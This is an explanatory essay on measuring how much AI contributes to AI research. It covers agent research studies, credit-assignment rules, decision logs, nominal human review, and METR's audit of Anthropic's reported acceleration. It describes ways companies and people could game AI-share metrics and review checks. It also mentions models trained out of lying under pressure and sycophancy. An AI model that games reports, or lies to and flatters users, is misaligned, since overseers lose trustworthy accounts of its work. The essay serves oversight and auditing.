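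The agents did all the engineering without help, so any measure based on code would put AI's share of these projects at about 100%. Their early ideas were also reasonable, and both sets of authors said these resembled their own first approaches. But the agents made poor choices about what to do next. They dropped promising ideas after tests on small or artificial datasets, and one that had planned about 42 hours of exploration settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticized the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of starting again, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

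The sample is tiny, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They released the reviews and invited other experts to check their judgment. A rerun of one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways, but they have not yet tested newer models such as Opus 5.

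Agents did much better when they could use a benchmark to check whether an idea had worked. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked teams of five Opus 4.8 agents to reduce ten known faults in small models, such as lying under pressure or agreeing with a user's mistakes. The agents proposed training methods, tried each for about 30 minutes on one chip and kept improving on the best scores for up to 48 hours.

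For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas for seven of the faults. Each had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers couldn't see a score and try again, while the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which probably scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison.

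Another of their tests is more useful for assigning credit. They started 30 runs from a human's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others, and the two groups did about equally well. The human ideas seem to have added nothing the agents couldn't find themselves. People still contributed a great deal to both groups. They chose the faults and the benchmarks, and the agents began by reading a survey of published research. For the fault of agreeing with users, 98% of the agents' methods built on a technique humans published in 2023.

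The benchmarks may be the most important human contribution, because they provided a way to evaluate results, a task the agents in the Kirgis study did badly. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that much alignment research has no such check, so both humans and agents could miss serious errors. A good score can also mislead. In Anthropic's earlier experiment, nine agents closed 97% of a performance gap, but the winning method's effect vanished on the company's production models, according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*. A company may therefore need to correct the credit it assigned for a result a few months earlier.

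### Three ways to divide the credit

The simplest rule is to credit whoever proposed the idea, but this rewards suggestions that take little effort. If an agent lists 50 ideas, the list will probably include the one the team ends up using, and the person who recognized it gets no credit. The rule also doesn't settle who gets credit when the person and the agent both took the idea from a published paper. METR's scale of invented, adapted and imported ideas helps with those cases.

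A better rule credits each contributor with what would be lost without them. Suppose we can score a project's result, and a researcher working alone would score 40, AI alone would score 10, and the two together score 100. The score would fall by 90 without the researcher and by 60 without AI, so she gets 90 and AI gets 60. These credits add up to 150 for a result worth 100, because half of the value depends on both contributors and is counted twice, so a company could quote AI's 60 to customers and the researcher's 90 to a regulator.

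The same rule assigns too little credit when contributors can replace each other, as in the runs that started from human ideas. Suppose a human idea scores 20 alone, the agents score 60 alone, and the two together also score 60. Removing the human idea doesn't lower the score, and removing the agents lowers it by 40, so nobody gets credit for the other 20 points.

Shapley values, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, always add up to the total. They imagine the contributors joining one at a time, credit each with the value they add on joining, and average over every possible order. In the 40, 10 and 100 example there are two orders:

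- If the researcher joins first, she adds 40 and AI adds the other 60.
- If AI joins first, it adds 10 and she adds the other 90.

Her average is (40 + 90) ÷ 2 = 65, and AI's is (60 + 10) ÷ 2 = 35. Equivalently, each gets credit for what they could have done alone, plus half of the extra 50 from working together.

| Rule | Researcher | AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposed it, if she did | 100 | 0 | 100 |
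| What would be lost without each | 90 | 60 | 150 |
| Shapley values | 65 | 35 | 100 |

AI's Shapley value also rises when AI gets better at working alone. If next year's model scored 40 by itself and the pair still scored 100, removing AI would still lower the score by 60, but AI's Shapley value would rise from 35 to 50.

The result depends on who counts as a contributor. If the chips count, and nobody can achieve anything without them, the averages over all six orders are 41.7 for the chips, 36.7 for the researcher and 21.7 for AI. Splitting the extra 50 equally is also a convention, and a researcher might reasonably object that she deserves more of it for knowing what to ask.

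Getting the numbers is the bigger problem. Chan and colleagues propose trials with humans alone, AI alone and the two together, which would supply the three scores the calculation needs. A company could run these trials on small projects with a clear measure of success, but it couldn't develop a frontier model three times to find out who deserves credit for the research direction. A score for "AI alone" also means little if people have already chosen the problem and the benchmark.

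### A log of major decisions

For large decisions, a company could instead record what AI proposed and what people did with it. Chan and colleagues suggest attaching a short survey to approvals that companies already require, such as the sign-off for a training run. The survey would ask whether AI generated the options, supplied analysis, drafted the memo, raised a risk that changed the decision, or made a recommendation that people adopted with little change. It would also ask how people oversaw the AI.

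Those answers would be more reliable with evidence attached. Each entry in the log could include the options, the place where each one first appeared, AI's recommendation as it stood before anyone decided, the final choice and the reason for any difference. It could also include the computing power at stake and the time people spent on the decision. For the filter project, the log might look like this:

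| Decision | What AI proposed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Which idea to try | Ranked the filter fourth of twenty | The team lead chose the filter |
| Size of the test models | Large ones | The team chose small ones to save machine time |
| What counts as a near-copy | 80% shared text | The agent applied its own rule |
| Whether to believe the gain | Accept it | A researcher repeated the run, then accepted it |
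| Whether to use the filter | Yes | The team lead agreed |

AI made one of the five decisions itself (20%). The final choice matched AI's recommendation in three (60%), and AI had some part in all five (100%). Publishing only one of these figures would repeat the problem with code shares, so the company should publish all three, or at least say which one it is using. It should also give separate results for the decisions that commit the most computing, since a choice about a large training run can commit thousands of times as much as a choice about a pilot.

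Even a match doesn't show that AI made a difference, because the team lead might have used the filter anyway. To find out, the company could take a random sample of decisions and ask people to write down their own choice before seeing AI's recommendation. Suppose that in 100 cases they already agree with AI in 70, switch to its recommendation in 18 and keep their own choice in 12. The final decision matches AI's advice 88% of the time, but AI changed only 18% of the decisions. Both numbers are easy to collect, and outsiders would learn much more about who is steering the research from the two together than from either alone.

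### How people could game the log

The easiest way to understate AI's contribution is for a human to restate the AI's proposal. Suppose a researcher asks a model for five research directions, picks the best, rewrites it in her own words and submits it under her name. The log then records the idea as hers and AI's role as support. She may not intend to deceive anyone, since people forget where ideas came from.

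An auditor could catch some misattributed ideas by choosing logged decisions at random and searching the company's AI records from the preceding weeks for the same idea. If the model suggested a filter on Monday and the researcher proposed it on Thursday, the log entry should record that order. The order doesn't prove she got the idea from the model, because she may have asked a leading question or already had the idea. Labeling entries "human first", "AI first" or "unclear" would therefore be more accurate than forcing a choice between human and AI. The search would still miss chats on personal accounts.

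A company that wants to report a high share of ideas and decisions as coming from AI can have a researcher tell an agent her idea and ask it to write the proposal. Recording the prompt along with the proposal would expose this. The company can also have an agent list every plausible option before each meeting, so that whatever people choose counts as proposed by AI. Requiring the agent to commit to one recommendation would prevent this.

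Companies could also choose which decisions to log. Adding dozens of minor settings that agents picked would raise AI's share, while calling a large experiment routine would keep an agent's decision to launch it out of the log. Requiring an entry for every run above a fixed amount of computing power would make both harder, because an auditor could compare the log with records of chip use. The rule would help less with decisions that use little computing power but turn out to matter, such as dropping a good idea after one small test.

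## Human approval: when sign-off makes AI work count as human work

In the filter project's decision log, the agent recommended using the filter and the team lead agreed. She may have spent an hour on the results or clicked "approve" between two meetings, and the log would list the decision as hers either way. Nominal review, which is formal approval given too quickly or shallowly to change the result, is a loophole in any rule or metric that treats approved work as human work. A company can lower its reported figure for work done by AI by adding an approval button, without changing what the agents do.

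### What a click can change

In Anthropic's index, a person at AL4 "supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs". Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) point out in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that this description doesn't require the person to understand what she approves.

Suppose a company's agents finish 200 tasks a month without human review, which is AL5. The company adds a manager who approves each task in five seconds, or 17 minutes a month. A grader reading the records sees that a human approved every output and may move all 200 tasks to AL4. The company can then announce that none of its research is fully autonomous. A strict grader could object that a five-second approval is the "little" involvement AL5 allows, but only if the records show how long each approval took.

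These clicks wouldn't lower the share of work at AL4 or above. The company could lower it by having its agents stop after each stage and wait for a "yes", which would leave a record much like that of a person closely directing an agent, at AL3.

The phrases executives use when reporting the share of code written by AI also don't show how carefully people reviewed it. Google's "reviewed and accepted by engineers" and "approved by engineers" could each describe a change that someone studied for an hour or one that someone approved after barely looking at it.

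### How much people still read

The review bottleneck that Anthropic reported is some evidence that its engineers still read code, because review wouldn't delay work if it took no time. The bottleneck also gives them a reason to read less. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who wrote that "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". His remark describes only his own practice, but Bodkin and colleagues also note that no frontier developer has published a measure of how well its staff understand what agents produce.

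The best data come from a mid-sized software company that is not a frontier AI developer. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. The paper attributes a smaller increase to AI, about 1.46 times for the same developer. Total pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them rose 1.5-fold.

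| Share of all pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| A person approved it without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An AI tool reviewed it | about 19% | about 84% |
| It merged | 91% | 85% |

The company could truthfully report that engineers reviewed 68% of its changes, although they commented on only 21%. An approval without comment can still follow a careful reading, but the typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month while approving twice as many silently, and the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Almost all of the additional reviews were silent approvals.

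### Why flat merge and revert rates prove little

He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, and the share of pull requests that undo earlier ones (reverts) fell slightly. A flat merge rate can't show that quality held up, because lenient review makes merging easier.

Reverts are better evidence because they happen after merging, but they count only the faults that somebody notices and chooses to fix by reverting. The share of pull requests that are reverted can also fall while reverts rise, if pull requests grow faster. He and colleagues estimate that AI use raised reverts per developer 1.4-fold and all pull requests 1.8-fold. They also found no disproportionate rise in authors having to fix bugs within 7 or 14 days of merging AI-labeled changes. They treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say the results can't rule out slower problems such as code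 that is hard to maintain.

The problem is worse in research code. If the near-copy filter deleted good documents, nothing would crash and nobody would have a reason to revert the filter. The team would see a slightly worse model and might draw the wrong conclusion about repeated documents.

When He and colleagues compared the same author's pull requests in the same month, AI-labeled ones drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first human review to merging. The study therefore doesn't show that people review AI code less closely than other code. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) similarly found 11.8% more rounds of discussion on AI-written code. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that four of five agents drew more comments than human authors did, though their changes merged faster.

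Bodkin and colleagues' data help to reconcile these results with the thinning of review. They analysed public AI projects on GitHub and found that by mid-2026 human reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of the early-2024 rate for changes with traces of AI use, and to 46% for other changes. Reviewers seem to be giving each line less attention whether or not it shows traces of AI use, so a rule that monitored only AI-labeled changes would miss much of the decline.

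### AI reviewing AI

AI tools now do some of the code review. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* cites GitHub as reporting that more than one in five reviews on its platform involves an agent. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) identified 2.83 million agent-written pull requests and found an AI review on 8.8% of them. The number with an AI review grew from under 100 in the first quarter of 2025 to about 80,000 in the third. In 84% of cases, the same product wrote and reviewed the code. These counts are minimums because they depend on signatures that AI tools leave behind, and they don't include human reviews.

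Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* that 61% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular projects had no recorded review. Of the rest, 59% had reviews only from AI, so people reviewed 16% of the total. But in projects that received pull requests from both agents and humans, people reviewed about 30% of the agents' and 31% of the humans', so most of the apparent neglect of agents' pull requests is due to which projects agents work in.

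About 26% of human comments on the agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% of human comments on the humans' pull requests. A developer may also read an agent's code carefully before opening the pull request, which leaves no record of the review.

Anthropic estimated that having its automated Claude reviewer read every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot's website. People had missed all of those bugs, so the estimate shows that AI review can catch some of what people miss, but not that Claude reviews better than they do.

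### Two legal precedents

Under EU law, a computed result can count as an automated decision even when another company makes the final one. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that rest "solely" on automated processing and significantly affect people. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a bank a computed score for a loan applicant, and the bank refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied the score and the bank had made the decision. In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court reasoned that companies could otherwise get around the restriction.

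For AI research, the equivalent question is how strongly the outcome depends on the AI's output, regardless of who signs off. But "draws strongly" sets no numerical threshold, and as with the decision log, a high rate of agreement isn't enough to show that the outcome drew strongly on the AI's output.

New York City took a different approach in Local Law 144, its hiring-algorithm law, which it began enforcing in July 2023. Employers that use certain automated tools to screen candidates must commission a yearly bias audit and publish a summary. The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city's rules narrowed this to cases where the employer relies only on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer whose recruiters weigh the score alongside other factors can decide that the law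 doesn't apply, and nobody outside the company sees that decision.

Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students check 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices to applicants. They couldn't say how many of the others were breaking the law, because an employer without an audit may have concluded that its tool was out of scope. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of New York City's enforcement of the law. The city's consumer protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, but state auditors found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies.

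A transparency law that exempted "human-supervised" research and let companies define supervision would probably have the same result. Regulators would struggle to tell companies with real oversight from those that define supervision loosely.

### Three tests of a review

Regulators could instead set tests that any claimed review must pass. Suppose two research teams at one company each approve 400 agent-written changes a month, averaging 200 lines. Both can report that engineers approved 100% of their AI-written code. An outside evaluator secretly adds 30 changes, each containing one deliberate error, to each team's review queue.

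| Test | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent reviewing | 160 | 8 |
| Review time per thousand lines | 2 hours | 6 minutes |
| Changes rejected or altered | 48 (12%) | 4 (1%) |
| Planted errors caught | 21 of 30 (70%) | 3 of 30 (10%) |

Six minutes per thousand lines is about a third of a second per line, and nobody reads code that fast. Review time is therefore useful for exposing the worst cases, but a long review time is weak evidence of careful review, because a reviewer can open a change and leave it unread.

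The share of changes rejected or altered is harder to interpret. Team B's 1% could mean that nobody is checking the changes or that its agents rarely make mistakes. A team could also raise its share by asking for a renamed variable in every tenth change. Evaluators should therefore count only alterations that affect what the code does.

Planted errors can distinguish between the two explanations for Team B's 1%, because the reviewers have known errors to find. With 30 errors the estimates are rough, about 52% to 83% for Team A and 3% to 26% for Team B, but the ranges don't overlap. The errors should resemble real ones, such as a filter that deletes mathematical proofs, and the company's software must block the changes from merging even if a reviewer approves them. The evaluator should insert the errors after any AI reviewer has finished. Otherwise the test measures the AI reviewer, which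 is useful but doesn't show whether a human supervised the work.

For the many research contributions that aren't code changes, Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits". Independent auditors pick a finished contribution, such as an experiment or a new training method, and call in the people responsible at short notice. In a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, those people explain without AI help how it works, why they designed it that way and what the results were. If they can't, the company pauses any release that depends on the contribution until they understand it.

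If people couldn't explain a quarter of a company's contributions, auditing 17 chosen at random would have a 99% chance of finding at least one of these. If they couldn't explain 5%, it would take 45 audits to have a 90% chance. No frontier developer has tried such audits, and a company might resist giving auditors the months of access they would need to ask good questions.

### When light review is the right choice

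Careful review takes time and isn't always worth it. Anthropic reports that Claude needs fewer corrections from staff than it did a year ago, even on the hardest tasks. If the agents have become more reliable, it makes sense to read less of what they write, much as programmers trust a compiler without checking the machine code it produces.

Whether Team A's extra review time is worthwhile depends on the error rate. If 5% of agent changes contain a serious fault, agents produce 20 such faults a month. Team A misses 30% of them and merges 6, while Team B misses 90% and merges 18. Team A's extra 152 hours therefore prevent 12 faults, at about 13 hours each, which is probably worthwhile. If only 0.1% of changes are faulty, the same monthly hours prevent one fault every four months or so, at more than 600 hours each. Most managers would choose Team B's approach for plotting scripts, though perhaps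 not for code that controls a large training run.

A company that relies on this argument should be able to show its error rate. It could have independent engineers carefully re-read 300 randomly chosen changes after they merge, which would take 120 hours at Team A's pace. If they found no serious faults, the true rate of serious faults would probably be below 1%, or below about 1.4% if they miss 30% of faults as Team A did. A drop in corrections isn't enough evidence, since reviewers also make fewer corrections when they stop looking.

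Shallow review is evasion only when a company uses it to put work in a more human category. Team B could honestly report its changes as agent-written with spot checks, and an index could record them at AL5 without implying wrongdoing. For code, companies could publish three shares instead of one: changes that a person reviewed to a tested standard, changes that a person only approved, and changes that no person looked at. The company studied by He and colleagues could already come close by using comments as a proxy for a tested standard. Its shares would be 21%, roughly half, and about a third.

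## METR at Anthropic: an outside check of internal data

Most figures that AI companies publish about their own research come from records only the companies can see. In 2026 Anthropic showed many of its records to METR. A small METR team studied them from 12 August to 29 October and published its assessment on 5 November. The team wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any speed-up came from AI, and whether anything was likely to hold progress back over the next year.

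### What Anthropic showed METR

METR got more access than it had expected, as Brinsa reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). The list that thezvi quotes from the assessment includes:

- benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks and what agents spent on them
- historical data on how efficiently Anthropic trains its models and uses its chips
- computing power used for training, headcount, and how much progress Anthropic credited to particular staff
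- lines of code and pull requests, for the whole company and for some research teams
- spending on agents over time
- surveys of self-reported uplift, by team
- internal documents about research that AI had done autonomously
- about 15 interviews with key staff

METR worked only from records and interviews. It did not request or receive access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic for their benchmark scores. Anthropic also withheld a few things it considered too sensitive, and the interviews left out the most sensitive topics.

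Two Anthropic researchers collected data for METR, analysed it and commented on the work. METR believes that nobody at the company knows more than they do about measuring acceleration. Their help probably prevented many mistakes, but it also means that Anthropic employees did part of the analysis. METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access to their models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

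METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. METR could disclose any redactions and say whether a finding depended on the redacted material. It submitted a report of about 100 pages. In the public version, METR freely gave its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic also removed the detailed description of the data, so the list above is a summary.

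### How a benchmark index gives "1.9 times as fast"

The best-known finding rests on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI designed the original to combine results from many benchmarks into one score. A plain average of percentages would be a poor measure of progress, because a model can't gain much on a test that it already nearly passes. Epoch AI's index instead gives each model an ability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a steepness, a. It then finds the values that best fit all the known results under this formula:

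expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Suppose a is 1 for two benchmarks, an easy one with D = 0 and a hard one with D = 3. If a model's ability rises from 2 to 3, its expected score goes from 88% to 95% on the easy benchmark and from 27% to 50% on the hard one. The gains look very different, but both correspond to one point of ability. Anthropic's version may differ in detail.

To measure acceleration, METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025. If they had risen by 10 points a year before and 19 after, the acceleration would be 1.9. METR could date models that Anthropic never released by the day most employees got access. Outsiders who track only public launches would miss the newest models, and Infobae reports that these models are why METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 in Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5.

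METR's main analysis gave 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval is too narrow because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, and other choices move the estimate further.

One is the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. The results show which tasks are harder, but the assumption helps determine how much harder, and so how many points a model earns for solving them. If a different assumption turned the 19 points in the example into 11 or 29, the acceleration would be 1.1 or 2.9. These are the lowest and highest accelerations METR got by varying the assumption, and it said most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

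The estimate also depends on which models the analysis includes. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that it falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. This may be because Anthropic improved unusually slowly before late 2025, so its recent pace looks better against its own past than against all companies' past. METR lists this slow start among the reasons its estimate might be too high.

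A single good model could also produce a bend in the line. Suppose scores normally rise by 10 points a year and one unusually large model adds 9 more. Progress that year would look 1.9 times as fast, but scores might rise by only 10 points the next year. thezvi says that someone looking only at public models could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was such a jump and that the underlying pace hadn't changed. Scores kept climbing quickly in newer internal models, which makes that explanation less likely, but only Anthropic has tested those models.

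### What METR's staff concluded

METR judged overall that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but it wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times that rate. This range came from the staff's judgment rather than a formula, although thezvi calls it a confidence interval. The staff weighed the benchmark trend with everything else they had seen, including the evidence that Anthropic redacted, and they didn't all agree.

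The conclusion went against what METR would have expected. METR's summary, reproduced in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, explains that research gets harder as the easy gains run out and that progress depends heavily on growing computing power, so a large acceleration would probably need remarkable growth in something else. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to thezvi. A conclusion is somewhat more convincing when it changes a sceptic's mind, though outsiders can't see most of what changed METR's.

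METR says the true figure could be lower, because AECI measures tasks with checkable answers and progress on vaguer work may be slower. It could also be higher, because the index has sometimes understated how much models' real-world effects grew, and some growth rates had recently risen again. The bias towards checkable tasks seems the most serious of these concerns. In the Kirgis experiment, agents did all the engineering on two research papers but chose badly what to try next, and a model could gain many points on AECI without getting much better at making those choices.

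METR also saw no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power that would stop further progress within 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. Anthropic redacted the analysis.

### Where the 80% comes from

METR first considered whether faster growth in training compute caused the acceleration in progress, and is confident that it didn't. Anthropic uses more computing power for training every year, but steady growth can't explain why progress sped up. If computing power quadrupled every year both before and after October 2025, it would contribute the same amount to progress in each period.

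That still leaves AI, extra staff, better ideas and more computing power for experiments as possible causes. METR relied mainly on judgment to divide the credit among them. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff had no consensus. METR estimated that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, and that other factors probably played a large role in late 2025.

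No record contains this number, because it depends on how the year would have gone at Anthropic without AI. The effects of hiring and AI are also hard to separate, since each new researcher gets more done with agents.

Even if 80% is exactly right, the effect of AI depends on how the gains combine. If gains add, the old pace is 1 and the extra is 0.9. AI's part of the extra is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.72. If gains multiply, AI's factor and the other factor must give 1.9 when multiplied together, and AI gets 80% of the logarithm:

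AI's factor = 1.9^0.8 ≈ 1.67

The other causes then contribute a factor of 1.9^0.2, or about 1.14, and 1.67 × 1.14 gives the original 1.9. The methods give similar answers here, but the difference between them increases as the acceleration grows.

Neither answer is close to the 12-fold productivity gain that staff reported in October. They reported it through emoji reactions in informal Slack polls, and it was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. Under Redwood's rule of thumb, an uplift of 12 makes progress almost 3 times as fast. Working backwards, AI's part, a factor of 1.67 to 1.72, would need an uplift of only 3.5 to 3.8. Redwood's constants are guesses, so this doesn't prove that staff exaggerated, but we'd expect this gap if many of them were thinking about how long their current tasks would take by hand.

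### Has AI doubled Anthropic's pace?

Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at AI causing a sustained doubling of the pace of progress. The table applies METR's 80% estimate to several estimates of the total. METR made that estimate for its own overall judgment, so the other rows are only illustrations.

| Total acceleration | Where it comes from | AI's part if gains add | AI's part if gains multiply |
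|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | Including other companies' models | 1.32 | 1.31 |
| 1.5 | Low end of METR's interval | 1.40 | 1.38 |
| 1.9 | METR's main analysis | 1.72 | 1.67 |
| 2.0 | METR staff's overall judgment | 1.80 | 1.74 |
| 2.8 | High end of METR's interval | 2.44 | 2.28 |
| 3.0 | High end of staff's judgment | 2.60 | 2.41 |

If the total speed-up is 1.9, AI's part is below the threshold of 2 even if AI caused all of it. If AI caused 80%, the total would have to be 2.25 (if gains add) or 2.38 (if they multiply) for AI's part to be 2. Both totals are well within METR's range, so the public numbers aren't enough to tell whether AI's part reached the threshold.

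The choice of baseline alone could decide the result. The policy wording that Chan and colleagues quoted in March compares against AI progress from 2018 to 2024, whereas METR compared against Anthropic's progress up to October 2025. If progress in that later period was already 20% faster than in 2018 to 2024, the factor of 1.67 attributed to AI becomes 2.0 against the policy's baseline. The word "sustained" also needs a definition, since the three newest models in METR's data finished training between July and October.

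In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, in which, according to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

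METR is right about that, because "less than 2" is true of both 1.97 and 1.2, and a reader would reasonably imagine something in between. According to thezvi, Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5. The two bounds, published a few weeks apart, left readers to guess where between them the company's own estimate was. METR concluded that the public August report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

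Ajeya Cotra thinks Anthropic has probably crossed the threshold already, based on her own reading of her colleagues' report and of the policy. METR's separate review of the August report was more cautious and covered only the models of mid-July. The public numbers support Cotra's view if the total is higher than about 2.3, if the total is at least 2 and AI deserves more of the credit, or if the right baseline is slower than METR's. None of these would be surprising, but the public has no good way to tell which of them are true.

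Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, replied to METR on the day of publication. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". He didn't say whether the company had crossed the threshold, but he promised an analysis in the coming weeks that is meant to cover where Anthropic stands against the policy.

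### What the redactions cost

McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. According to ETV Bharat, he defended them by arguing that the causes of the speed-up are commercially sensitive and that publishing them could show other companies how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that concern METR. METR recorded this rationale without endorsing it.

The second argument is serious. If the most informative evidence is, for example, a training method that agents improved, publishing it would help others copy the method. But the argument also suits the company, and nobody outside can tell how much of the hidden material would help a competitor. A figure for how much time staff spend on each kind of work probably wouldn't help competitors much.

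Hiding the evidence does more damage because the evidence was hard to interpret. METR says that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to fit the pieces together. Readers are therefore missing more than details, since another competent team might have reached a different number from the same documents.

| Finding | What outsiders can do | What they have to trust |
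|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores rose 1.9 times as fast | Test the public models themselves | Anthropic's scores for unreleased models |
| Training compute didn't cause the speed-up | Estimate Anthropic's computing power from outside | Anthropic's internal figures |
| AI caused about 80% of it | Question the reasoning that METR published | METR's judgment of the redacted evidence |
| No major bottleneck for 12 months | Wait and see | METR's redacted analysis |
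| Staff feel 12 times as productive | Compare with other surveys | That the polls reflect research staff as a whole |

The first row should improve with time. If Anthropic releases one of the internal models and says which one it is, anyone can test it and compare the result with the score METR used. Anyone can already check the scores for the older public models this way. But outside tests of public models are getting less informative. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

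A company can keep evidence from readers without redacting anything, by leaving it out of the report. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on specific redactions. But the report relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that readers couldn't see. METR explains in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it did not assess whether Anthropic should have left them out.

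A second evaluator could work from the same documents without seeing METR's conclusions, and both could publish their estimates. If one estimate were 1.3 and the other 2.5, readers would learn how much the result depends on judgment, without any trade secrets being revealed. Anthropic could also agree to publish the redacted evidence after 18 months, when a roadmap is worth less to competitors. METR did get one useful concession that others should copy, a table in its public report of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

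### Checking a figure every quarter

An 11-week investigation is too slow and expensive to repeat for every number a company publishes. Routine figures, such as the share of merged code that AI wrote, the hours that agents ran or the share of tasks that AI led, need a narrower check. They're also easier to check than the 80%, because each measures something that happened.

Suppose a company reports that AI led 26% of its research tasks last quarter, based on the logs of its agent platform. An auditor would first want to know that nobody has edited the logs. Each night, the company's software could send the auditor a fingerprint of that day's logs, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the logs' content. Months later, when the auditor opens a day's logs, it can compute the fingerprint again and check that it matches the one it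 received.

Fingerprints don't help if some work never reached the logs. Agents might run on a second platform, or a team might use another company's tools. Anthropic's published count of 30,000 agents, for example, covers only its most-used internal platform. To check for missing work, the auditor can use records of computing power, which the company already has to keep to pay its bills.

Suppose invoices and chip records show 10 million chip-hours spent on running agents for research, but the logs cover only 7 million. If the logs miss roughly the same share of tasks as of chip-hours, 30% of the work is missing from the sample. AI led 26% of the 70% that the auditor can see, or 18% of all the work. The true share could be anywhere from 18%, if AI led none of the missing tasks, to 48%, if it led all of them.

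Now suppose the company shows that 2.5 million of the missing chip-hours were customer tests misfiled as research. That leaves half a million of 7.5 million hours unexplained, and the range narrows to between 24% and 31%. The upper end is more likely than it looks, because unexplained agent time is by definition work in which agents took part. Work that people do without agents won't show up in this check, so the auditor needs project plans and calendars to find it.

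The auditor would then pick tasks to examine. It should do this only once the logs can no longer be changed, so that nobody knows in advance which tasks to tidy up. A simple random sample can miss the work that matters most. If a company logs 1,000 tasks and 10 of them use half of its computing power, a random sample of 50 has only about a 40% chance of including any of the 10. The auditor could choose half of its sample at random and the other half with each task's chance of selection proportional to the computing power it used. For each task, it would read the original messages, prompts and code changes and check whether the company's label fits.

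Interviews can find AI use that the logs leave out, provided that the company doesn't choose who is interviewed. METR's 15 interviews with key staff suited its question, because it needed people who understood the whole research effort. For a routine check, the auditor should pick names at random from the payroll. If one researcher in ten regularly uses a tool that the company doesn't log, 15 random interviews have a 79% chance of reaching at least one such researcher. The auditor could ask each person to go through last week's work in order and compare the answers with the logs. People will mention an unlogged tool more readily when describing their work than when asked whether they've broken the rules.

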